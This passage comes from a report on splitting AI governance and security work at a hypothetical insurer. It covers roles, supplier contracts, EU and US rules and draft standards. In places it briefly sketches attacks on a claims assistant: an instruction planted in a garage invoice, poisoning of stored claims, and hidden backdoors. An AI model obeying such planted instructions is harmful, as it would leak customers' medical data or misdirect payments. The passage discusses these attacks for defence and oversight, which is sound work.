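For the claims assistant, the insurer might divide the work as follows. Each row has one accountable person, in bold.

| Task | Board | System owner | Governance team | Security | Developers | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Sees a yearly summary | Reports new uses | **Head of governance**; team keeps the list | Looks for unlisted AI tools on the network | List models, data and permissions | Compares the list with suppliers' invoices |
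| Threat model | Hears about the worst routes | Explains how claims handling really works | Describes the harm to customers | **CISO**; team leads the work | Draw the data flows | Checks that changes reopened it |
| Tests | Sees results against the tolerance | Sets minimum scores with the governance team | Compares the scope with the record of harms | **CISO**; team runs the attacks | Run the tests of ordinary change | Has a sample of tests repeated |
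| Release | Hears about exceptions | **Head of claims**; decides within the tolerance | Checks the evidence against the criteria | Reports open weaknesses | Install only the approved version | Reviews past approvals |
| Monitoring | Gets quarterly figures | **Head of claims**; has handlers check sampled decisions | Follows complaints and appeals | Watches for attacks | Maintain logs and alerts | Checks that alarms led to action |
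| Switching off | Hears about long stoppages | **Head of claims**; keeps staff ready for the fallback | Checks that the fallback exists | May stop payments without asking first | Build and test the switches | Watches a drill |
| Notification | Hears about serious cases | Finds the affected customers | **Head of governance**; team informs authorities and customers | Establishes what the attacker did | Retrieve the logs | Checks that messages went out on time |

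Each task needs one named person who is accountable for it. If two people are named, each can assume that the other has dealt with it. Naming a department doesn't tell staff whom to call outside office hours. Each accountable person also needs a deputy with the same authority.

The inventory matters because it is how the insurer would find out that a team has quietly started pasting customers' letters into a free chatbot. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which draws on 27 interviews with senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water companies, treats this "shadow AI" as a failure of governance and assurance rather than purely of individual behaviour. That is a good reason for the head of governance to answer for the inventory, although the specialists are more likely to spot the chatbot in the network traffic.

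The tests are the hardest row to assign. The head of claims has a launch date to meet, the developers would be testing their own system, and the governance team can't judge whether an attack was skilful. That leaves the CISO, who would then also have to answer for accuracy on handwritten forms, which isn't a security matter, and would need to borrow a data scientist for it. Alternatively, an insurer can split the row in two, with one person responsible for attacks and another for ordinary change, as long as somebody checks that together they cover everything.

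For example, a new model version involves all three jobs. The developers notice that the version number has changed and block the new version from making payments. They and the specialists rerun the tests, and the CISO confirms that the results are complete. If the results meet the criteria, the head of claims decides whether to release the version. If they don't, the head of claims can only refuse it or take the matter to management. Six months later, an auditor picks this update at random and asks for the evidence that was available at the time of the decision.

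In a small company, one person may hold several roles, but someone else should still check their work, even if the checker is a director from another department or an outsider paid by the day.

### Who leads across all the systems

The table covers one assistant. Someone also has to lead the work across all of a company's AI systems, set common rules and settle disputes between departments.

One arrangement puts the CISO in charge of AI governance. The CISO's team already monitors systems, reads logs, responds to incidents at night and deals with suppliers' weaknesses every week. Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026) argues that CISOs need to help shape the use of AI because the business will introduce it with or without them. The report's much-quoted figure, that 96 per cent of CISOs are now responsible for AI governance and risk management, comes from an Oxford Economics survey of 650 CISOs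 in nine countries in July and August 2025. Splunk, which sells security and monitoring software, paid for the work. Oxford Economics' page *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a consulting report in partnership with Splunk.

The 96 per cent is decent evidence that nearly every CISO has some responsibility for AI, but it doesn't support Splunk's conclusion that CISOs are the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations. The researchers asked only CISOs, and a survey of chief lawyers or data officers might have produced a similar percentage. CISOs may also share the responsibility with others, since the same report describes them as members of committees that vet proposed uses of AI.

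The main objection to this arrangement is that many failures involve no attacker, so a CISO may never hear of cases like the eleven households whose claims the assistant wrongly closed. The CISO would also set the rules for safeguards that their own team operates. In Splunk's survey, 78 per cent of CISOs worried about their personal liability for security incidents, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. A CISO who fears being sued over an attack has a strong reason to end automatic payments and may give little weight to the longer wait for customers.

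A second arrangement puts one senior manager in charge of AI, security and data risk. Many incidents involve all three. If a planted instruction makes the assistant email a stranger's medical invoice, that is an AI failure, an attack and a data breach, and three separate heads might start three investigations where a single manager could run one. That manager can also decide quickly whether to pay for weekend checks or lower the payment cap, because they are responsible for both the security budget and customers' complaints.

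But few people know all three fields well, and the manager may give the least attention to the one they know least. The manager may also settle disagreements so smoothly that the rest of management never hears about them. Specialists who think an exception is reckless need a way to tell the board. Internal audit has to stay outside the manager's department so that it can check the department independently.

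In the third arrangement, everyone keeps their existing duties and a committee coordinates them. The consultancy Deloitte argues for shared responsibility because the CISO's work now involves decisions that belong to other executives. It asks who owns the risk when everyone owns AI, and calls for clear decision rights and named owners. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine likewise argues that the teams that control the systems, budgets and decisions behind a risk should be responsible for it.

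That article relies on a survey in Fastly's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026). Fastly sells network and security services and paid the agency Sapio Research to survey 2,000 IT decision-makers across 21 regions, starting in September 2025. The respondents worked for large organisations and answered online, according to Fastly's press release, *AI-First Businesses are Paying an “AI Speed Tax”*. Seventy-three per cent said the CISO is ultimately responsible when a breach occurs. But only 43 per cent felt it was clear who is responsible for incidents, and another 43 per cent felt it wasn't. The questions covered cybersecurity incidents in general, so the answers can't show who leads AI governance.

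Fastly also compared companies that call themselves "AI-first" with the rest:

| Answer | AI-first | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The CISO is ultimately held responsible for breaches | 79% | 57% |
| It is unclear who is responsible for incident response | 51% | 23% |
| Average time to recover from an incident | 6.8 months | 3.9 months |

The report's summary applies the 51 per cent to "businesses" in general, but that figure is for AI-first businesses only. The figures also don't show that unclear ownership slows recovery, because AI-first companies may have more complicated systems, which would make it harder both to assign responsibility and to recover. They do support the narrower point that many companies have decided whom to blame before deciding who does what.

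A committee can make this worse, because it spreads responsibility among all its members. It is also slow. If the insurer's committee meets every 28 days and the supplier announces model changes 14 days ahead, half of the new versions will go live before the next meeting. The people named in the table should therefore decide on individual releases, while the committee can set the rules and review exceptions afterwards.

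On those terms, the third arrangement would probably suit the invented insurer, which has one important AI system and a head of claims who understands it. A company with thirty such systems would have thirty system owners with different ideas of what is acceptable, so putting a senior manager over all of them becomes more attractive. Having the CISO lead makes most sense where attacks are by far the largest danger and wrong decisions do little harm, for example if the AI only sorts technical logs.

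### How the professions work together in practice

Most of what researchers know about cooperation between governance teams and security experts comes from interviews, and the early ones show how little contact there was. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. All 28 called the security of AI systems important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that the common machine learning libraries were already secure against manipulation. Some organisations expected their service providers to handle the problem.

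*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reported on 15 interviews with practitioners. In eight of them, practitioners described defences specific to machine learning, which they had often built into the data pipeline and didn't connect with security. A security specialist who asked such a team to list its safeguards would have received an incomplete list. One participant had seen AI system gaps exploited by ordinary criminals, who probably didn't know that researchers have a name for it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations put in more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target.

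Interviews from 2025 and 2026 describe more contact and a good deal of friction. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described departments working in isolation and said it was unclear who was responsible for compliance. Technical staff, particularly in cybersecurity and data analytics, talked about weaknesses in the system, while marketing and business development staff tended to see accountability as the job of the compliance department or the external provider. At the insurer, a sales manager with that view would see no reason to mention that the new app encourages customers to send photographs.

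*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) reports that public-sector project teams often described their relationship with compliance teams as adversarial. Compliance staff rarely took part in development. They became involved when a project needed approval, and the project then had to change its scope, sometimes several times. Some organisations had responded by adding governance experts to project steering teams.

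Red-teamers face the same timing problem. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that development is typically complete before their work begins, so a finding about the basic design threatens the delivery date. One interviewee mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides. Companies that test mainly to satisfy a regulator tend to do only the minimum required. The insurer can avoid some of these problems by having the specialists review the design before anyone signs a contract, when a permission can be removed without expense or delay.

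Security staff also need the governance team's help. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security operations staff discuss using language models for their own tasks. One asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" Those in the EU contradicted one another about the law. One was convinced that there were no regulations, while another considered them "showstoppers", especially for automation. A lawyer on the governance team could presumably have cleared this up quickly.

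A workshop can improve cooperation, up to a point. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup whose AI governance officer had worked alone to translate legal requirements for the developers. After a joint workshop, the developers treated governance as their concern too, but they had not become legal experts, they had no more time than before, and the officer was still responsible for compliance. The insurer should expect roughly the same. People notice more when they work together, but the insurer still needs someone responsible for each task.

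None of these studies measures whether joint teams have fewer failures than separate ones. The closest evidence is in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which examines 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. Compliance with the relevant parts of the EU AI Act was 17 times as high when the organisation had detected the incident itself. The paper warns of selection bias. A well-run company is more likely both to find its own failures and to follow the rules, so monitoring may not be the cause of the higher compliance. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that, in the opinion of 62 per cent of respondents, shared responsibility improves response times, but this figure is not based on measured response times.

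The argument for joint work therefore rests on reasoning. For example, neither profession has all the figures it needs to decide on the payment cap, and interviewees describe what tends to happen when one of them decides alone. The argument is respectable, but any promise to a board that a joint team will halve the number of incidents would be a guess.

### What the insurer can test, and what the supplier has to show

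*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) sets out three lines of responsibility within organisations that provide AI services: the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department that checks it, and internal audit. The insurer does not see their work. Some participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* felt at the mercy of third parties' compliance, and some were certain that accountability ultimately lay with the AI provider.

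A customer whose medical invoice has reached a stranger will complain to the insurer, which chose the supplier and decided what to connect to the supplier's model. The law also gives each company its own duties. The insurer therefore has to find out which of its questions it can answer by testing and which only the supplier can answer.

| Question | What the insurer can test | What it has to request |
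|---|---|---|
| Does the model handle the insurer's claims correctly? | Nearly everything, with its own past claims | A list of known limitations |
| Can attachments manipulate it? | A copy of the whole assistant, with permission | Attack results with the version, number of attempts and safeguards switched on |
| Has the model changed? | A fixed set of claims every morning | A version number with every answer, and a description of each change |
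| Who at the supplier can read customers' emails? | Almost nothing | An independent auditor's report on access, a list of subcontractors and retention periods |
| Did someone tamper with the training data or the model? | Very little, since a backdoor stays hidden without its pattern | Records of where the data came from and who could alter the model |
| How fast does the service recover? | Its own fallback | Past outages and the results of the last recovery exercise |

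The morning test needs a sensible threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the insurer sends the same 50 claims every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a different decision through ordinary variation. At least one decision will then differ on about 40 per cent of mornings, so an alarm at the first difference would be useless. An alarm at three differences would go off falsely on about 1.4 per cent of mornings, or about once in 70 working days. If an unannounced change alters one decision in ten, this alarm has about an 89 per cent chance of going off on the first morning. If the change alters only one in twenty, the chance falls to 46 per cent, and the insurer may need a few days to notice.

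Somebody has to read the supplier's evidence critically, because an auditor's report covers only a particular scope and period. A report on the supplier's data centres doesn't cover the model, and a report for the year to March doesn't cover changes the supplier made to the system in June.

In *The IIA's New Three Lines Model for Risk Assurance*, the vendor Hyperproof gives the second line the task of defining how a company audits its technology vendors and what an acceptable security audit looks like. At the insurer, the governance team would therefore work with the specialists to write down what evidence it requires, before the purchasing department asks for prices. If the team waits until the head of claims has chosen a favourite supplier, a missing document will easily seem like a minor detail.

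### Terms for the contract

A contract can give the insurer enough warning, information and time to look after its own system, although it can't make a model robust. Five subjects are most important for the contract to cover.

**Model changes.** The insurer can work out how much notice it needs by adding up the time its checks take. If specialists need ten working days for attack tests, then claims handlers three to judge difficult cases, developers two for repairs and the release gate five, the total is 20 working days, or four weeks, so fourteen days' notice would be too short. A right to keep using the old version for three months would be even more useful, because the first test may fail. The term should cover changes to the supplier's filters and default settings as well as to the model, since any of them can change the answers. An urgent security repair can't wait four weeks, so the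 contract could require the supplier to notify the insurer the same day, and the insurer could let claims handlers approve payments until its tests are finished.

**Logs.** The insurer's own logs contain what it sent and what came back, but not what happened in between, such as a filter removing half of an attachment. The supplier should record the time, the model version and each filter's action, and hand over these records on request. It has to keep them for longer than an attack can go unnoticed. The invented poisoning went unnoticed for 30 working days, or 42 calendar days, so a supplier that deletes its records after 30 days would have lost those from the first 12 days. The drawback of longer storage is that customers' medical invoices would stay on the supplier's computers for longer. The insurer could instead keep the full texts itself and ask the supplier to store only reference numbers,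 versions and filter actions.

**Vulnerability notices.** The supplier should tell the insurer about a serious weakness within a fixed time, say 24 hours after confirming it. The notice should state the affected versions, whether attackers already use the weakness and what the insurer can do before a repair is ready. It should go to an address that someone checks at weekends too. The maker of the extraction program and any subcontractors that handle the insurer's data need the same term in their contracts. The insurer should promise the same in return, since an attack on its assistant may also work on the supplier's other customers.

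**Testing rights.** The insurer needs standing written permission for its attack tests, an assurance that the supplier won't block its live account, and a test environment with the same filters as the live service. For the supplier's own computers, the insurer has to accept a summary of an independent penetration test that gives the scope, the date and any serious findings still open. The insurer should make sure it is allowed to show its own test results to auditors and regulators.

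The insurer has to be able to change suppliers, and the supplier may also end the contract. If moving to another model takes four months and the supplier can leave with one month's notice, staff have to process claims without a model for three months. At their pace of 150 claims a day, the backlog would reach 21,000 after 60 working days. The supplier's notice period should therefore be at least as long as the move. The contract should also state that the instructions, logs, test claims and examples belong to the insurer, in what format the supplier returns them, and when it deletes its copies and confirms this in writing. The insurer could check whether four months is realistic by running its fixed set of claims on a second supplier's model once a year.

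A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for an insurer with 10,000 claims a month. The insurer can then look for a reseller that offers better terms, or limit what it connects to the model. For example, if the supplier won't promise notice of changes, claims handlers could approve the payments the assistant proposes whenever the morning test raises an alarm. The governance team records each refused term in the risk register, with the name of the person who accepted the resulting risk.

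Compensation is a weak substitute for these terms. Suppose the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, 60,000 euros, and a leak of medical invoices costs the insurer 400,000 euros. Even if the supplier pays the full 60,000 without a dispute, the insurer bears the remaining 340,000, and whoever obtained the customers' invoices still has them.

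## What laws and standards require of each team

Some of the terms the invented insurer wants from its supplier are already legal duties, or soon will be, but which duties apply depends on what the AI system does. The EU's AI Act applies most of them only to high-risk systems. One group of these systems is used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The other group is products, such as lifts and medical devices, that use AI for safety and fall under the product laws listed in Annex I.

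The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because for private insurers Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not settling claims. Suppose the insurer builds a second assistant on the same language model to read applicants' medical reports and propose health insurance premiums. That assistant would be high-risk. The insurer would be its provider, because it puts the system into service under its own name, and its deployer, because its own staff use it.

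### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, act to reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Article 15, which also covers faults and attacks, requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

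Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and record-keeping, and a record of who is responsible for what. Insurers can meet most of these requirements by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial law. They still need the Act's own processes for managing risk, monitoring the AI system in use and reporting serious incidents.

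Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A well-trained claims handler who isn't allowed to overrule a proposed premium lacks the required authority.

The Act addresses companies and leaves the division of work to them. The insurer could divide it like this:

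| Duty | Who produces the evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Governance team writes the risk file; specialists add attacks, and the business department adds harm to customers | System owner |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Developers test each group and condition; the business department supplies the right answers | CISO, or a head of data science if the insurer has split the testing |
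| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Security specialists supply the threat model, attack tests and repairs | CISO |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Governance team collects the procedures and the list of responsibilities | A member of management |
| Oversight in use (Article 26) | Business department records training, overruled decisions and sampled checks; developers keep the logs | System owner |
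| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Governance team, with the data protection officer | Head of governance |

The Act requires the provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for meeting the requirements. For the pricing assistant, the insurer assesses conformity itself, without an outside body. A manager who signs the declaration therefore relies entirely on the evidence in the table, and should have someone independent check that evidence before signing.

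The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is much more useful to the maker of a system that stays the same for ten years than to an insurer that launches the pricing assistant in November 2027 to qualify for it. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model three months later and the change counts as significant, every provider duty applies at once.

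The Act, as amended, also affects the insurer's dealings with its supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Breaching this duty can now lead to fines. If the insurer instead buys a finished claims product and turns it into a pricing tool, the original maker has to hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The governance team should check for this restriction before the developers start work.

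The governance team could also save some work on the impact assessment, because it may now refer to the data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Some duties still apply to the claims assistant even though it isn't high-risk. Providers and deployers of any AI system have to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level. Data protection law applies as well, and customers have to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

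### The draft cybersecurity standard, step by step

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how to protect a system against data poisoning or planted instructions. European standards are supposed to provide those details. They are voluntary, but once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

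The relevant document for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, a draft European standard ("prEN" marks a draft). CEN/CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 and warned that it may change without notice and that nobody should call it a European Standard yet. A supplier that advertises "compliance with prEN 18282" is therefore claiming to comply with a text that may be different next year. The draft is written for high-risk systems but can apply to others, so the insurer could also use it for the claims assistant.

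The work begins with the circumstances: what the system is for, how it operates and which assets need protection. CEN/CENELEC distinguish circumstances, which are specific and short-term, from the environment, which is structural and long-term. At the insurer, the connection to the payment tool is part of the environment. A storm that keeps the fraud investigators busy for a week is a circumstance, and the specialists will probably learn about it only if the claims department takes part in the work.

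The draft next covers vulnerabilities, then threats, and requires links between the two. One vulnerability of the claims assistant is that the model receives instructions and customers' text in a single sequence. The matching threat is a dishonest garage that plants an instruction in an invoice. Specialists can do most of this work, and they can reuse the threat model if they have kept it up to date.

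In the fourth step, the specialists determine which cybersecurity risks are relevant. This step includes risk acceptance and a link to the measures that control the system's risks in general. The specialists hand their results to the governance team at this step.

The longest part deals with measures. For most kinds of attack, it distinguishes measures that prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Suppose somebody poisons the insurer's store of settled claims. The insurer could have:

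| Type of measure | Example for the store of settled claims |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Add a claim to the store only after a handler has checked it |
| Detect | Raise an alert when one garage's average payment rises |
| Respond | Stop the assistant from using the store |
| Resolve | Restore a copy from before the first false claim |
| Control | Cap daily payments, so that an undetected attack costs less |

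The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws in this way. Threats to generative models, including language models, get only about a page, without the five headings. An insurer worried mainly about instructions hidden in invoices will probably need more detailed guidance, such as OWASP's lists.

Some providers can't take every measure. The insurer, for example, can't inspect the data on which its supplier trained the model. In such cases, CEN/CENELEC let the provider take alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The insurer might rely on the supplier's records and a tighter payment cap. The specialists should write the justification, and somebody on the governance team should read it as sceptically as a regulator would, because a provider can easily call a measure "not reasonably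 attainable" when it is only too expensive.

The next step is testing. Besides tests for particular attacks, the draft has a clause on composite and red-team testing, which suits attacks that combine several small weaknesses. The last step is to document everything from the circumstances to the test results and to provide instructions for use, which matter to the people who oversee the system. For example, if the specialists know that the assistant is easier to manipulate through long attachments, the claims handlers should be able to read that in the instructions.

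A provider can complete all these steps and still suffer a successful attack, and the draft states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. It covers only security problems specific to AI. Conventional security, such as protecting the mail server or the payment key, is still necessary, but other standards cover it.

### Robustness, risk management and quality

A separate robustness standard will cover ordinary errors, but it is much less advanced. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the project's start date and EN 18229-5 as the planned number. The duties for Annex III systems start to apply just under sixteen months later. If the standard isn't ready by then, the insurer will have to justify its own robustness tests, for instance why it measured accuracy on phone photographs and why it considered a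 given drop tolerable.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly not meant for managing risks that organisations face. Damage to property counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The insurer's risk register contains both kinds of risk. The theft of 90,000 euros falls outside the draft because it harms the insurer. A leak of medical invoices and a wrongly high premium fall within it because they affect people's rights.

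The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't give acceptable levels. The governance team therefore has to propose how many applicants per thousand may receive a wrong premium, explain the figure and get management to approve it. The draft also sets requirements for management's responsibilities and staff competence, and providers must evaluate the remaining risks both individually and together.

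The quality management standard is the furthest along. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was approved in June and that the Commission is expected to publish its reference in the Official Journal later in the year. Until the reference is published, following the standard creates no presumption of conformity. The standard turns the Act's requirements into verifiable processes, including those for risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

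| Document | Subject | Latest reported status | Main work at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | AI-specific attacks | Draft out for comment, May 2026 | Security specialists |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project started in August 2026 | Developers and business department |
| prEN 18228 | Risks to people | Draft out for comment, May 2026 | Governance team |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June 2026; Official Journal reference expected in 2026 | Governance team and management |

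Under the amended Article 17, the quality management system has to be proportionate to the provider's size, but every provider must still apply the rigour and level of protection its AI system needs to comply. A provider with twelve employees may write a five-page procedure and a bank a fifty-page one, but both have to test the payment cap.

### Two management systems with one set of processes

Many companies already have a certified system for managing information security under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent standard for managing AI. Both standards cover how an organisation manages its work rather than how well a particular product performs, so neither certificate proves that an AI system meets the AI Act.

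The two standards share a structure, and both require an organisation to define the scope of its management system, give leaders responsibility, plan for risks, provide competent staff, carry out the work, check the results and correct what went wrong. The organisation can therefore use the same processes for both when it handles training, document control, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. In an annex to the cybersecurity draft, CEN/CENELEC similarly recommend setting up an AI management system and including AI in the existing information security management system.

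ISO/IEC 27001 assessments cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, while ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI systems may affect individuals and society. When the insurer's developers want to give the claims assistant access to medical reports, they could fill in a single change request. The security specialists assess whether an attacker could obtain the reports, and the governance team assesses whether the assistant needs them and how a mistake would affect a customer. The request goes ahead only when both teams have answered. An internal auditor can later use it to check both management systems.

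A shared process can also hide a difference in scope. If the insurer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the computer centre but not the claims department, an auditor who assumes that both management systems have the same scope may never ask how claims handlers use the assistant. The governance team and the CISO should compare the two scopes before merging anything.

### NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act

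Three other EU laws deal with cybersecurity whether or not a system contains AI.

The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and requires their management to approve and oversee the measures. Insurance isn't on its list of sectors, but a cloud company that runs the insurer's language model may well be covered.

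DORA, which covers most insurers, also regulates financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, as claims settlement probably is, the contract must cover matters including service levels, audit rights and exit arrangements. If the supplier refuses these terms, the insurer can't just record the refusal in its risk register, as it could for a term the law doesn't require. It has to find another supplier or stop relying on this one for that function. Security specialists should specify the access and tests they need, while the governance team checks the contract and keeps the required register of suppliers.

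The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to design their products securely and to deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. They would apply to the maker of the insurer's extraction program, and may also apply to the insurer if it gives customers an app with a camera button.

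The European Union treats a high-risk AI system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions. This does not cover the article's accuracy and robustness requirements, so a developer who relies on it alone would be wrong to tell the governance team that the system meets all of Article 15.

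### Guidance from the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. *Map* establishes what a system is for, where it works and whom it could affect. *Measure* covers tests and monitoring. In *Manage*, the organisation decides which risks to treat first, responds to them and plans for recovery. The insurer's governance team would lead Govern and much of Map, the specialists and developers would do most of Measure, and the head of claims would make the decisions in Manage with help from both.

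The official revision of the framework is partly political. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update VCAT March 2026* (2026) lists removing references to misinformation and diversity among the agency's tasks. That task doesn't concern the framework's four functions, so a company that has organised its work around them has little reason to wait for the revision.

For cybersecurity, NIST has an older framework that groups desired outcomes under the functions Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as IR 8596, applies this framework to AI. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting AI-enabled attacks. The first is the most relevant to the claims assistant. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of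 Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions power grids and customer service among its examples.

The December 2025 version of the profile is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. As of mid-November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The planned control overlays are more detailed. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system. According to an outline from NIST (2026), the developers match attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to SP 800-53 controls, identify the controls an organisation should already have, and adapt the rest to the use case. Each entry lists the attack it addresses and the stage of the AI system's life to which it applies. The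 entries are closer to a work list for specialists than anything in the AI Act.

The overlays assume that a company already has a risk management process and has implemented the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate impact, so they won't help a company that has no security programme. Specialists can't implement them alone, because the controls that NIST proposes to include range from penetration testing to consent and notices about personal data, which the governance team would have to handle.

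The insurer would need the overlays on generative AI and agents, but the first overlay covers predictive AI, using recruitment and machine maintenance as examples. The overlay on agents is planned last. NIST intended to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) listed a concept paper and the outline for predictive AI, but no public draft, so the schedule has probably slipped.

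The new title follows from the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to change older documents. A guide to "SI systems" can therefore apply to an ordinary claims assistant.

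### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They set out what developers, operators and those who control the data should do. The insurer is an operator and, since it builds its own assistant, also a developer.

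ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it isn't one of the standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the Act. But it is useful to a company that wants a finished text now, while prEN 18282 is still changing.

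The British code covers more of the joint work in one document. Its 13 principles deal with supply chains and testing, but also with human responsibility and what an organisation tells users and affected people. A CISO who works through the code has to ask who oversees the assistant and what customers know about it. But the principles don't go into much depth, and nobody could design an attack test from them alone.

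### Should security have its own standard?

Specialists have good reasons to want separate standards, because designing an attack that adapts to a model takes different skills from deciding whether an insurance premium treats people with diabetes unfairly. Few people could write or audit both kinds of requirement. The committee behind the European drafts also divides the work. CEN/CENELEC name a cybersecurity working group as the source of prEN 18282, while DIN lists robustness under a group for "foundational and societal aspects".

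Separate standards can also change at different speeds. New attacks appear every month, but a company's reasons for its limit on wrong refusals may hold for years. If one document covered everything, each new kind of attack would mean revising a text that lawyers and consumer groups had taken years to agree on. Since results from prEN 18282 go into the general risk process, in theory companies don't have to assess the same risk twice.

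The handover between the drafts is awkward in practice because they define risk differently. The cybersecurity draft defines a cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects it with harm to an organisation. The risk management draft covers harm to people and excludes risks that organisations face. If a specialist reports that "an attacker could take 90,000 euros through the claims assistant", the report fits the first definition but tells the governance team very little about harm to people. Somebody still has to ask whether the same attack could delay customers' payments or expose their records.

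The separation also means that some cases may be handled by neither team. Suppose the pricing assistant misreads a blood pressure value in a scanned medical report and proposes too high a premium. Until someone finds out whether the scan was poor or the report was tampered with, each team can cite a document that assigns the case to the other. The different timetables make this worse, because a company that works through the standards as they appear may have thorough documentation on attacks long before it has the same for bad scans.

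People from different professions could still misunderstand each other when working from a single document. NIST's profile combines governance and technical outcomes, yet *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance challenges and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes participants raised.

No study seems to have compared companies that follow separate standards with companies that follow a combined one. On the arguments alone, separate standards are better for test methods and technical measures, where detail matters most and changes fastest. They are a poor guide to organising the work, because a company that runs a separate project for each standard, with its own manager, files and auditor, will probably keep its governance and security teams working apart.

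The insurer can avoid this by keeping its single record of harms and noting in each entry which standards apply. The entry on wrong premiums would refer to all four European documents, and one person would be responsible for the whole entry. Article 17 already requires the provider's quality management system to set out who is responsible for what, so that person could sensibly be named there. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether this works by picking one attack from the specialists' file and seeing whether the governance team's risk file lists the harm it would cause.

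## Responding to incidents together

One of the harms in the hypothetical insurer's record will eventually happen, and the governance team and security specialists will have to respond before they know the cause. The insurer may have practised responding only to attacks.

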